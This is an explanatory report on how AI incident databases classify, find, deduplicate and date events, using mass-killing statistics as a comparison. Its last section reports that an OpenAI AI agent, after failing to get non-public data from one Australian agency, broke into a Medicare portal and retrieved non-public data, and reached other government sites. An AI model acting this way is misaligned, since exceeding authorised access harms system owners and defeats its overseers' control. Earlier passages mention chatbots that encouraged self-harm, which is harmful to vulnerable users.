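The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy sorts AI incidents by cause. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed it to label what a system was for, what technology it used, and which technical fault led to the harm. The framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sorts incidents by harm, separating tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as discrimination.

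The MIT AI Risk Repository has two schemes. Its causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it happened before or after the system's release. Its domain taxonomy sorts risks into seven broad areas, such as misinformation and malicious use. The table applies all four schemes to the Kansas police lieutenant who used licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife. The labels are illustrative, and an editor might choose others.

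| Taxonomy | What it sorts by | The Kansas case |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Goal, technology and technical fault | Reading licence plates; image recognition; unsafe access |
| CSET | Type of harm | Intangible harm: loss of privacy |
| MIT causal | Who or what caused the harm, intent and timing | Human; intentional; after release |
| MIT domain | Area of risk | Malicious use, or privacy and security |

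The last row shows how categories can overlap. One MIT subdomain covers malicious surveillance and another covers the exposure of private information, and a coder has to choose between them. The definition of the subdomain "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" also includes student plagiarism and the creation of sexual images to humiliate someone. A reader who sees 193 incidents under that heading on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page might reasonably assume they were all fraud.

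Labels on intent are even easier to misread. The same page lists 988 incidents, with 416 marked as intentional and 281 marked as caused by humans. Even if all the human-caused incidents and the eight marked "other" were intentional, at least 127 would be marked as both intentional and caused by an AI. The taxonomy counts a harm as intentional if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so a system doing exactly what its owner wanted can qualify without being malicious.

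Sidhu and colleagues group MIT's domain taxonomy with the schemes that sort by harm, but Mylius (2025), who applied it to the database, describes it in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* as a list of risks with no categories for death, financial loss or property damage. A fatal self-driving car crash would probably go under "lack of capability or robustness", as would a chatbot's arithmetic errors. Mylius therefore added separate severity ratings for ten kinds of harm, adapted from CSET's framework.

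CSET's coders also test whether an incident involves "AI harm", meaning a harm to somebody or something that a coder can link directly to the behaviour of an AI system. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* give the results with and without this test. Arts and entertainment has more incidents than transport among all those the charts cover (35 to 28), but fewer among those that meet CSET's definition (19 to 21).

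CSET's coders had labelled 214 incidents by the time of *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). An earlier version of their labelling scheme, applied to 100 incidents, had a field for deaths. Coders marked it "true" for eight incidents, so a count restricted to fatal incidents would have left out the other 92.

Incidents can also be sorted by how they came to light. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Somebody suffered actual harm in 38% of them. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 attacks and failures seen in real use, but in only five of the 285 security weaknesses that researchers disclosed or demonstrated. If researchers publish twice as many demonstrations next year, the share of events with actual harm will fall even if agents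 are no safer.

### Why technology categories age

Duwe found that drug-related massacres were the only new type of mass killing to appear in the twentieth century. Categories of AI technology, however, can become outdated within a few years.

Today's chatbots are based on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of technologies drawn up before then would now put most incidents under "other". That category would grow every year, but an analyst could conclude from its growth only that the taxonomy was out of date.

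The GMF labels show this process partway through. On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the technologies that coders most often marked as near certain are visual object detection (74 incidents), image segmentation (50) and convolutional neural networks (47), all typical of image recognition. "Transformer" is not among the five most common labels of this kind, though coders marked it as only "potential" in 33 incidents. The most common goal is autonomous driving, with 37 incidents, compared with 18 for chatbots. Taken as a picture of AI in 2026, these figures would overstate the share of image recognition.

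GMF has no fixed list of technologies, so coders can add one when it appears. This keeps the "other" category small but makes old and new labels hard to compare, because nobody could have used a label before it existed. Sidhu and colleagues see no easy solution, since categories lose their meaning if they are never revised, but continual revision makes the series less comparable over time. A new label can also become too broad. Transformers now process images and speech as well as text, so the label covers nearly every new system and no longer helps distinguish between them.

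Conversely, newer taxonomies fit older systems poorly. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) sorts 6,639 incidents into 20 categories of weakness in large language models, plus one called "out of scope". Biased hiring tools and surveillance drones fall under "out of scope", although both were standard examples of AI harm ten years ago. Kumar and colleagues' registry leaves out deepfakes, while deepfake video is the most common system purpose in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*.

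Harm categories should last longer, because a person who loses their savings suffers the same kind of loss whatever software the thief used. GMF's goals probably fall somewhere in between, since people have wanted machine translation for decades but hardly anyone was generating video in 2015.

Technology labels are also weak because they depend on news reports, which seldom describe how a system works. When Pittaras and McGregor tested GMF on 41 incidents, coders with doctoral-level training could mark only 49% of their labels as "known" and the rest as "potential". They assigned each incident nearly four technical causes on average, so the counts for individual causes add up to far more than the number of incidents. A rise in one of these counts may mean only that coders have become more thorough.

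### How often coders agree

Researchers test a set of categories by giving the same events to two coders who cannot see each other's answers. Simple percentages can mislead, because coders often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders each label 90% of events as harmful. Even if they assigned those labels at random, they would agree on 82% of events (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa corrects for this chance agreement. A kappa of 0 means the coders agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 means they agree perfectly. If these two coders agree on 90% of events, kappa is only 0.44, or (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82).

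Good records and simple categories make it much easier to sort events consistently. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 failures of AI services into four technical causes, such as faults in infrastructure or in a model's configuration. They used a written rulebook that two of them had tested and revised on a pilot sample. When the team relabelled 31 of the failures as a check, agreement between the labels was high (kappa = 0.89).

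Coders who rely on news reports agree less with each other. Mengesha and colleagues asked people to decide whether incidents matched two precise descriptions, one of injuries or damage involving self-driving cars and the other of chatbots that encouraged self-harm. Average kappa between pairs of people was 0.56 for the cars and 0.68 for the chatbots. A language model agreed with the people slightly better than they agreed with each other, at 0.69 and 0.81. But only three or four people took part in each test, and the researchers suspect that one participant may have seen the model's answers.

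Severity is even harder to classify. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts rated ten incidents. It measures their agreement with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, so a 2 against a 3 lowers the score less than a 1 against a 4. Agreement was only 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the EU AI Act's levels of risk, which run from minimal to unacceptable.

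The team then compared eight language models with the answers that the two experts agreed on after discussion. Several models matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement on severity. This comparison slightly favors the models, because an answer reached through discussion contains fewer mistakes than one person's first attempt. On the EU levels, four of the eight models did worse than chance. The researchers asked one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the reasoning behind the ratings and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 reached the experts' level on every taxonomy. The clarifications address errors on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may be smaller on new incidents.

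Misclassified events, like missed ones, do not distort a trend if the error stays the same from year to year. Mylius estimated from spot checks that the MIT tracker's tool rated severity differently from a human in about one incident in five. But the tool used the latest version of Claude Sonnet, so an update could change the ratings even if the written categories stayed the same. The MIT team plans to reclassify every incident with its new model and instructions. That will keep the series internally consistent, but charts made before the change will not match those made after it.

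The OECD's monitor classifies events partly by how the press covers them. Its software labels each article about an event as describing an incident, a hazard or neither, and the OECD gives the event the most common label. If one newspaper reports that a chatbot injured somebody and two others write about harm that chatbots might cause, the OECD labels the event a hazard.

Kumar and colleagues report no kappa because their second reviewer could see the original labels. Instead, they tested how much the debatable labels could change their results, which is more useful to anyone quoting their figures. Coders had marked 113 records as debatable on whether the AI agent had acted by itself. Among the records in which an agent did act, 33% involved actual harm. When the researchers assigned the debatable cases to make this share as small or as large as possible, it ranged from 27% to 42%.

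### A class that grows when its boundary moves

A hypothetical database records 200 AI incidents in each of two years. Each year's total includes 60 ordinary scams, 50 false stories, 30 fake videos in which a celebrity recommends a worthless investment, and 60 incidents that don't involve deception. In the first year, the editors file the celebrity videos under false information because the videos are untrue. In the second, they decide that the purpose is theft and file them under fraud.

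| Category | Year 1 as published | Year 2 as published | Year 1 under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| False information | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Everything else | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Fraud appears to rise by 50% and false information to fall by 38%, although only the way incidents are filed has changed. Because the total is constant, an alert reader might notice that one category gained exactly the 30 incidents that the other lost. If every kind of incident had also increased by 20% in the second year, the gain and loss would no longer match, and the published figures would show fraud up by 80% and false information down by 25%.

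## How events are found and which are missed

Researchers can apply an inclusion rule only to events they know about. They learn of mass killings mainly from police records and news coverage, and each omits some events that the other includes.

### Gaps in the FBI's homicide reports

A search usually begins with the FBI's Supplementary Homicide Reports, which include killings that no national newspaper covered. Researchers pick out every incident with at least four victims and look for details elsewhere. But police departments send these reports voluntarily, and some send none. USA Today checked the FBI's data on mass killings in 2013 and found it only about 61% accurate, according to Pew Research Center's *Why timely, reliable data on mass killings is hard to find* (2014). The data omitted some killings and miscategorised others.

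That figure does not show how far the FBI's total is from the true number, because some errors lower the total, as missing killings do, and others raise it. *Mass Murder in America* (Fox and Levin, 2021) describes a common mistake that raises it, in which a police department enters the wounded along with the dead, as evidently happened with the Jonesboro shooting. If the FBI had 61 of every 100 real mass killings and no false ones, the true total would be 64% higher than the FBI's. If it had as many false entries as missing ones, its total would be correct despite the errors in the list.

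The raw file is missing some years of data from Florida. Nebraska and Washington, D.C., began reporting homicides only in 2009, so a national count from the file covers more of the country after that year than before it.

Even very deadly attacks can be missing from crime data. The homicide reports omit the 2017 church shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in which a gunman killed 25 people, according to Nieman Lab's *How the AP, USA Today, and Northeastern built a database* (2022). The FBI's annual crime tables for 2012 list no murders in Newtown, Connecticut, despite the Sandy Hook shooting. Dillard explains in *Did the FBI say there were no killings at Sandy Hook* that the state police handled the case and sent in their data later. The killings now appear in the FBI's online database, which it updates more often, so the tables and the database can give different counts for the same year.

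Some analysts adjust the total for missing events without finding them. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, part of the US Justice Department, gives extra weight to submitted reports to account for missing ones. Its estimate for 1980 to 2011 is 987 incidents with four or more victims, or about 31 a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mass Murder with Firearms*. Weighting helps estimate a national total, but it cannot show where the missing killings took place or who died in them.

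### How Duwe found 909 mass killings

Duwe (2007) found the 909 cases in *Mass Murder in the United States* by combining official data with newspaper reports. For 1976 onward, he started with the FBI's reports, which show when and where most mass killings happened, and searched for news stories about each one. He checked that the police had correctly recorded each case as a homicide with several victims. He also added killings that newspapers had covered but police had not reported to the FBI. For earlier years, he relied on the New York Times.

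News coverage and police reports to the FBI miss murders for different reasons, so each can fill gaps in the other. A local reporter can still cover a murder that police do not report to the FBI, and police records may include a murder that editors ignore. Editors often overlook murders. The Congressional Research Service notes that a familicide may get only an article or two in a local paper. In the week after a gunman attacked military sites in Chattanooga, Tennessee, in 2015, five members of a family died in Modesto, California, four people died in Chicago, and five died in a stabbing in Broken Arrow, Oklahoma. According to an interview on the radio station WFDD, all three cases received far less national attention than the Chattanooga attack.

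Fox's team at Northeastern works much as Duwe does. It started from the FBI's reports, which Fox told Nieman Lab have "a rather high error rate", and used search engines and newspaper archives to fill the gaps. The researchers also asked Associated Press reporters for material from their notebooks and for court files. Fox found the FBI's data most useful for family massacres and for gang and drug killings that got no coverage.

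Duwe's search was much stronger for the later years, because before 1976 he had no FBI file to point him to killings that the New York Times did not report. Of the 909 mass killings he found, 649 date from 1976 to 1999, or 27 a year, and 260 date from the 76 years before, or fewer than four a year. Population growth and a real increase explain some of the difference, but so does the weaker early search, so the raw counts before and after 1976 are not comparable. This is less of a problem for Duwe's claim of an early wave in the 1920s and 1930s, since a poor search would make the count for those years too low, not too high.

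### Databases filled in backwards

Mother Jones began its database in 2012 and extended it back to 1982. People compiling a database this way hear about new attacks as they happen but have to search archives for old ones. If the search finds a smaller share of attacks the further back it goes, the database will show a rise even if attacks were equally common throughout.

Duwe compared the magazine's list with his own, which used nearly the same definition, with a minimum of four deaths. The magazine's list had 67 cases from 1982 to 2013, and Duwe's had 114. He published the comparison in Reason's *The Truth About Mass Public Shootings*.

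| Years | Duwe's count | Mother Jones's count | Mother Jones as a share of Duwe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–1989 | 25 (3.1 a year) | 8 (1.0 a year) | 32% |
| 1990–1999 | 42 (4.2 a year) | 23 (2.3 a year) | 55% |
| 2000–2009 | 29 (2.9 a year) | 20 (2.0 a year) | 69% |
| 2010–2013 | 18 (4.5 a year) | 16 (4.0 a year) | 89% |

The magazine's yearly average quadrupled between the first period and the last, while Duwe's rose by 44%. Adjusted for population, Duwe's rate was almost the same in 1982–1995 (1.50 shootings a year per 100 million people) and 2007–2013 (1.51), with a dip to 1.00 in between. The magazine's lower death threshold did not contribute to its steeper rise, because it added no cases in 2013.

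The shares in the table slightly overstate the improvement. Four of the magazine's cases are not on Duwe's list because he judged that they took place mostly in homes. Without them, the last two shares fall to 62% and 78%, but the improvement over time is still large.

Duwe thinks the magazine relied only on news reports, which are harder to get for older cases, but he could not be certain because it had published little about how it searched. The editors may have known about some of the missing attacks and rejected them. They made debatable choices, as with the two restaurant robberies of 1993. But a poor search of the archives better explains why two thirds of the cases from the 1980s are missing and so few from after 2010. If the editors applied the same judgement to every decade, they should have rejected a roughly similar share each time.

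Fox (2021), in *The Nature, Trends, Correlates, and Prevention of Mass Public Shootings in America*, puts more weight on the growth of public attention. Fox describes 2012 as a turning point, after which news organisations and academics frustrated by the FBI's data built more than a dozen databases, "some attempting to backfill cases retrospectively". The attacks of the 1980s happened before live video, rolling cable news and social media could make a local shooting national news. On this account, older events are harder to find because fewer people paid attention to them at the time.

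Lists of mass killings probably don't miss the deadliest public shootings, because these have always made the news. Anyone compiling a list in 2012 would have known about the 21 people killed at a McDonald's in California in 1984. The Congressional Research Service lists 13 public mass shootings with ten or more deaths between 1966 and 2013. Six took place in the 34 years to 1999, none between 2000 and 2006, and seven between 2007 and 2013. The numbers are small, but missing records are unlikely to explain the increase.

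Less deadly attacks are easier to miss. A shooting that killed four people in 1984 was almost certainly in a newspaper, but a researcher nearly 30 years later still had to find the article. Mother Jones missed about 17 of the 25 cases that Duwe found from the 1980s, all of them public shootings with at least four deaths.

Duwe was right that the magazine's list exaggerated the rise in public mass shootings, but a better search still finds an increase over a longer period. Fox, Duwe and the criminologist Michael Rocque combined FBI records, news reports and seven existing datasets into a list of 165 public mass shootings from 1976 to 2020. The yearly number roughly tripled over that period, and the rate per person doubled. Duwe's comparison, which found a flat trend, starts in 1982, when these shootings were already more frequent than in the mid-1970s.

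Duwe also found that the FBI's study of "active shooter" attacks from 2000 to 2013 omitted ten mass shootings he had counted. According to Reason's *The FBI Says 'Active Shooter Incidents' Are On the Rise*, those omissions were spread across the whole period, so they lowered the count without distorting the trend. More recently, Riedman Report's *Missing school shootings in the FBI's 2025 Active Shooter report* identifies four attacks missing from a list of 34.

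### Six filters between an AI harm and a record

Duwe could start from a police file, but there is no equivalent for AI incidents. Police investigate any killing they learn of, whatever the weapon, but no public body investigates every harm in which software played a part. Mengesha and colleagues describe the five steps that determine the share found, followed by the inclusion rule, as a funnel with six filters. The table follows two of their examples through the funnel: a fatal crash involving a self-driving car, and a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Some of the details are illustrative.

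| Filter | Fatal self-driving crash | Unfair credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: someone can notice the harm | Someone has died | Each applicant sees only a refusal |
| Attribution: someone recognises an AI failure | The car was driving itself | Applicants may not know that a model scored them |
| Recording: a record exists and survives | Police report and vehicle data | The lender's files, until it replaces the system |
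| Disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it | A regulator investigates | No applicant can afford to sue |
| Capture: the database picks up the report | International news | No journalist has covered it |
| Scope: the report fits the definition | Clearly | Probably, if it had got this far |

Like the crash, a killing of four people is hard to overlook, and police normally open a file. Most missed mass killings are therefore lost at a later step, when a department fails to report or a researcher fails to find an article. The credit-scoring case can be missed at the first step because nobody notices the harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* notes that harm spread over thousands of people may be impossible to observe in any one of them. The AIID's editors accept such cases, but someone has to discover the pattern first.

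Each filter removes some of the cases that passed the one before. If cases of one type of harm have an 80% chance of passing each of the six filters, about 26% reach the database. If cases of another type have a 50% chance at each filter, fewer than 2% do. A database could therefore contain about 17 times as many cases of the first type as of the second, even if both were equally common.

Mengesha and colleagues give a middling chance of inclusion to algorithmic bias revealed by lawsuits and to terrorism cases that governments keep quiet for national security reasons. Legal reporting duties will not necessarily make inclusion more likely. Companies in the European Union must report serious incidents to the authorities, but nobody has to combine or publish those reports, so a harm can pass the disclosure filter and still never reach a public database.

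Incident databases can miss a very large number of events. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found two individual cases from 2024 and six from 2025. They estimate that American users had millions of such conversations in each of those years. Most of these conversations probably led to no physical injury, and a private conversation rarely becomes news without an injury or a lawsuit.

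Compulsory reporting finds many more events. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, and their file contains 1,021 from 2025 that caused injury or property damage. That is more than half the number of incidents of all kinds that the AIID has ever collected. A database that relied on news reports would miss almost all of these crashes.

### Volunteers and an automated news feed

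By spring 2026 the AIID had received 5,866 submissions. Of these, 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named contributors, an average of 40 each, and 934 came from an unknown number of anonymous ones. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors find incidents passively, by reading an article that describes one and then submitting it. Some set up keyword alerts, or use language models and Google Translate to search foreign news.

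The database's coverage therefore depends heavily on what a fairly small group of people read. Recorded incidents in Brazil may increase if one of the most active contributors learns Portuguese, and coverage of a whole subject may decline if another takes a new job. Atherton's search of the Kosovo press had this kind of effect. The AIID is likely to miss harms reported only in local media that no contributor follows. It may also miss familiar harms, such as cloned-voice scams, that volunteers no longer think worth submitting.

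The OECD's monitor, AIM, uses software to sort news, so it can process far more than volunteers could, and its count does not depend on what contributors happen to read or whether they tire of the work.

AIM misses events that don't appear in its supplier's news feed. AIID contributors can submit court filings, academic papers and social media posts, so a discrimination case known only from a legal complaint can enter the AIID, but it can enter AIM only after the press covers it. AIM can also miss an event if reporters don't mention that the software involved was AI. A change of supplier, or a deal that adds a few hundred newspapers to the feed, could change AIM's count as much as a new contributor changes the AIID's.

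Both databases over-represent sudden, dramatic harm to people who speak English and can complain publicly. Both probably miss slow harms to poor or remote communities, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is complete.

Late discovery affects the AIID in almost the opposite way to Mother Jones. Contributors are still adding old cases, such as the Kansas lieutenant's arrest, which entered the database four years after it happened. A chart by event date will therefore undercount incidents in the most recent years until the late reports come in, and an analyst who reads it too early may see a fall that later disappears.

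### Estimating unseen events from two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate cases of disease that are missing from their records. With two lists of events, the simplest formula is:

estimated total = (events on list A × events on list B) ÷ events on both lists

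Suppose list A has 60 events, list B has 50, and 30 are on both. List B contains half of list A's events. If it also contains half of all events, there are about 100 events in total (60 × 50 ÷ 30). Together the lists contain 80 different events, so about 20 are on neither.

This works only if being on one list does not make an event more likely to be on the other. Suppose there were really 200 events, newspapers covered 100 of them, and both lists came from newspapers. The lists could have the same sizes and overlap as before, and the formula would still give 100, because it would estimate only the number of events that newspapers covered.

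The AIID and AIM come close to this situation, since Mengesha and colleagues believe that their sources overlap substantially. Both databases are likely to include a fatal robotaxi crash and miss an unfair credit score. Under the formula, the large overlap among famous cases would imply that few events were missing. The resulting estimate would probably look precise but be much too low.

Errors in matching, by contrast, raise the estimate. If an analyst recognises only 20 of the 30 shared events, perhaps because the two databases describe them differently, the estimate rises from 100 to 150. False entries also raise it because they match nothing on the other list. In Booty and colleagues' figures for 2017, Everytown listed 18 shootings with at least four deaths, the FBI's reports listed 22, and 10 were on both, which gives an estimate of about 40. The Congressional Research Service confirmed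 an average of only 26 a year from 2014 to 2023, so 40 is probably too high. If four of the FBI's unmatched entries were mistakes like Jonesboro, the estimate would fall to about 32.

A second list is most useful when it comes from a source other than the news. For self-driving cars, an analyst could compare the AIID with the crash reports companies must file, as Duwe compared newspapers with police data. No comparable set of reports exists for conversations about self-harm. For harms this private or widespread, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems.

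## Where one event ends and the next begins

Anyone counting events has to decide what to treat as a single event. This is easy for most mass killings, because one person attacks one place and the attack ends within minutes. It is harder when a killer moves on to a second place, or when an AI system repeats the same mistake thousands of times over several years.

### Time and place limits on a mass killing

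The FBI's 1980s definition of mass murder requires one event at one location. The Congressional Research Service explains that the FBI's definitions of spree and serial murder also depend on the killer's state of mind. A spree murderer kills at least two people in one event at two or more locations, without "cooling off" emotionally in between. A serial murderer kills in at least three separate events and cools off between them. In 2008 the FBI relaxed its description of mass murder, which now "typically" involves a single location and has no distinct gap in time between the killings.

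Other rules leave out the killer's emotions, which are hard to establish, especially if the killer is dead. Northeastern's database covers killings within a 24-hour period and sets no limit on distance. The 2022 federal law on benefits for traumatised officers requires a single event in "one or more locations in close proximity", and the Gun Violence Archive requires the same general time and location. Neither specifies a maximum distance.

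These rules give different results for attacks that start with relatives and move to a more public place, such as the FBI's nine cases from 2000 to 2013. Suppose a man shoots three relatives dead at home at 8 a.m., drives ten miles to his former workplace, and shoots three people dead there at 9.

| Rule | Minimum | Mass killings counted |
|---|---|---|
| FBI mass murder, 1980s wording: one event, one location | Four killed | None, because three died at each place |
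| FBI spree murder: one event, several locations, no cooling off | Two killed | One spree with six deaths, in a separate class |
| Northeastern: within 24 hours | Four killed | One, with six deaths |
| 2022 federal law: one event, locations in close proximity | Three killed | One if ten miles is close, otherwise two |
| Gun Violence Archive: same general time and location | Four shot | One if both places are the same general location, otherwise none |

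A stricter limit on place can raise the count as well as lower it. In 1913 Ernst August Wagner killed five people at home and at least nine in another town. These are two mass murders under a one-location rule, but one under a 24-hour rule if less than a day passed between them. A strict limit on place removes attacks with only a few deaths at each location and splits attacks with many deaths at each into separate events, so an analyst cannot correct for it with a single percentage.

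The 24-hour limit is the best of these for counting, because two coders with the same police timeline will nearly always agree on whether a case meets it. The limit is arbitrary, since it excludes a man who kills two people on Monday morning and two more on Tuesday afternoon, but it excludes the same kinds of cases every year. With "close proximity", coders can become stricter or looser over time without anyone noticing.

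Whether killings at several locations count as one event or more probably has little effect on American trends. The nine attacks in which a killer went from relatives to a public place occurred over 14 years, which is fewer than one a year, while the Congressional Research Service counted about 26 shootings a year with at least four deaths. The nine leave out similar cases, such as a robber who kills at several shops, but such cases would have to be far more common before a change in the rule could produce a trend.

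### Incidents, issues and variants in the AIID

AI incidents have no equivalent of the 24-hour rule. The OECD's definition covers "an event, circumstance or series of events" but sets no limit on how long a series may last. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to decide when an incident begins and ends, and whether a repeated failure is one incident or many.

Two years after the AI Incident Database (AIID) launched, its editors had a backlog of reports that described a risk but no harmful event. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed a separate category for these reports, the "issue". They borrowed the idea from computer security, which separates a known weakness in software from an actual data leak. In the announcement on the database's blog, McGregor and colleagues gave the example of research showing that small changes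 to a street sign could fool image-recognition software. The weakness counted as an issue because nobody had exploited it yet. The editors had never accepted such reports as incidents, so the new category did not lower the count.

A harder case in the backlog involved at least nine reports about Israeli forces using facial recognition at checkpoints for Palestinians. The editors held these back until someone reported that the system had misidentified a person. If they had instead treated the surveillance itself as a violation of privacy, the incident would have begun when the system came into use. It is also unclear whether each misidentification would be a new incident if all of them became public. Indexing each one by hand would quickly overwhelm the editors.

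The paper proposes calling an incident a "variant" if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database. Editors can file variants under the original incident and add a suffix to its number, so the third variant of Incident 500 would be AIID:500.3.

This method counts each kind of failure once per system, however many times it happens. A chatbot that gives one person dangerous advice adds one incident, and giving the same advice to 10,000 more people adds none. A newer model is arguably a different system, so the same mistake would count as a new incident. The count could therefore rise because companies release models more often, even if those models harm fewer people.

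McGregor and colleagues expected the AIID's growth curve to become "vertical" as companies released generative models. The database grew by at least 17 incidents a month in 2022, when its total more than doubled to slightly over 400 by December. It then grew by about 29 a month, reaching incident number 1697 by September 2026, which is faster but nowhere near vertical. One reason may be that repeated failures are filed together, and another is the editors' limited time.

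Records vary widely in how much they cover. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* mentions one record for a pile-up in a tunnel after a Tesla braked suddenly, and another for a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal crashes. Each counts as one incident. A fake video aimed at Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, has its own record, and so does an alleged Russian campaign of AI-generated disinformation across Latin America.

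The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is also a single record. A discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families, and the government eventually resigned. It is unclear when officials began using the faulty parts of the system. It is also unclear when the incident ended, since many children went into foster care and the harm to their families continued. If the editors had opened a record for every family, the database would have consisted largely of Dutch benefit cases.

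One record can cover many harms, so the number of records can be almost unrelated to the number of harms. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many instances of harm each AIID record about chatbots and self-harm covered. From 2024 to 2025, the number of records rose sixfold, from two to 12, while the estimated number of instances rose at least 5,000-fold, from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase in instances came from two composite reports, one about OpenAI's figures on users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about chatbot characters designed to promote harm.

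### How AIM's four-day window splits events

The OECD's monitor, AIM, is more likely to count one event several times, because an article that appears after its four-day window can start a new event. Mengesha and colleagues point out that articles about an incident often appear months or years later, as coverage shifts from first reports to analysis and trend stories.

They also show how much duplication can affect a trend. In AIM's records of chatbots and self-harm in the United States, they found eight matches from 2024 and 77 from 2025. Removing duplicates and composite reports left one individual case from 2024 and three from 2025. The raw count rose nearly tenfold and the cleaned count threefold, though a rise from one to three is too small to be reliable. Some of the excess came from composite reports, so the window doesn't explain all of it. But stories that interest the press get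 more follow-up articles, so growing interest in AI could raise the count by itself.

Newspapers also report on mass killings again during trials and on anniversaries. Fox's team has little trouble recognizing these repeats because the date, the town and the victims' names identify each killing.

### One grouping rule for three databases

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) pooled the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM databases and applied one grouping rule to all three. They counted each harmful event or ongoing episode, together with any later lawsuits or investigations, as one incident. They also checked whether each AIM report described actual harm that an AI system had contributed to. This left 9,001 incidents recorded between January 2016 and early September 2026, of which 6,129 came from AIM and 2,872 from the other two databases.

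AIM alone had listed 9,218 incidents in the spring, but it contributed about a third fewer than that to the pool. Some of its records were merged with each other or with incidents in the other databases, and others didn't meet the criterion for harm.

The 1,901 AI incidents in the paper's subtitle are only part of a total of 9,001. The researchers wanted to know whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of risk that later caused harm, so they kept only incidents involving a company that had filed reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission both before and after the incident. The remaining incidents are not a representative sample. Malicious use and misuse account for 43% of all the incidents but only 8% of the 1,901, partly because the records of many scams and fakes do not name the organisation whose AI system was involved.

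The grouping rule works well for lawsuits but sets no limit on the length of an "ongoing episode", so a disinformation campaign that produces hundreds of fake videos over three years can count as one incident.

Dates are another weakness, because only 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents have a recorded date for when the harm began. For the others, the researchers mostly used the date under which a database lists the incident. Where both dates exist, the listed date is later by a median of 117 days, and for a quarter of incidents by at least 485 days. A gap of 485 days always crosses a New Year, so switching from one kind of date to the other would move at least a quarter of these incidents to a different year. Some records give only the year the harm began. The researchers date these 1 January, which inflates the count for the first quarter of each year.

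### A country and a month for the Medicare breach

A database may also need to say where an incident happened, which can be difficult even when the facts are well documented. For example, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised because its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation in June 2026.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the main case from documents released in parliament. OpenAI had asked an AI agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September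 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, and staff there saw the message the next day. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported the government's announcement on 24 September.

| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Country of the developer | United States | OpenAI is an American company |
| Country of the server | Australia | The portal belongs to an Australian agency |
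| Country of the people affected | Australia, or none | OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's personal information |
| Month of the event | June | The agent broke in on 19 June |
| Month of discovery | August or September | OpenAI knew by August, and Australian officials learned of it in September |
| Month of publication | September | The government announced the breach |

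The same breach could therefore appear under either of two countries and in any of three months, or under no country at all.

The rule about affected people is the hardest to apply. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, call the breach significant because most Australians deal with the agency. By that reasoning, nearly the whole country would count as affected, but a coder looking for a specific person harmed by the breach might find nobody.

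Even the date of an event can depend on the time zone. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) gives the prime minister's date for the breach, 18 June, while the documents put it on 19 June. Both can be right, because 4 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra was 11 a.m. on 18 June in San Francisco. If the agent had broken in at 4 a.m. Canberra time on 1 July, a database using Californian time would have recorded the breach in June and one using Canberra time in July.

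The number of events is uncertain too. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that summarises press coverage, says OpenAI's model reached four Australian government systems in June. At the start of October, ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) added another agency, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions a sixth government site. A database with one record per website would have kept growing for weeks after the first announcement, while a database with one record per cause might have listed a single incident throughout.

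If AIM's four-day window runs from the first article, its method could instead split the story into at least three events: the announcement on 24 September, OpenAI's appearance before a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, and the release of the documents on 23 November.

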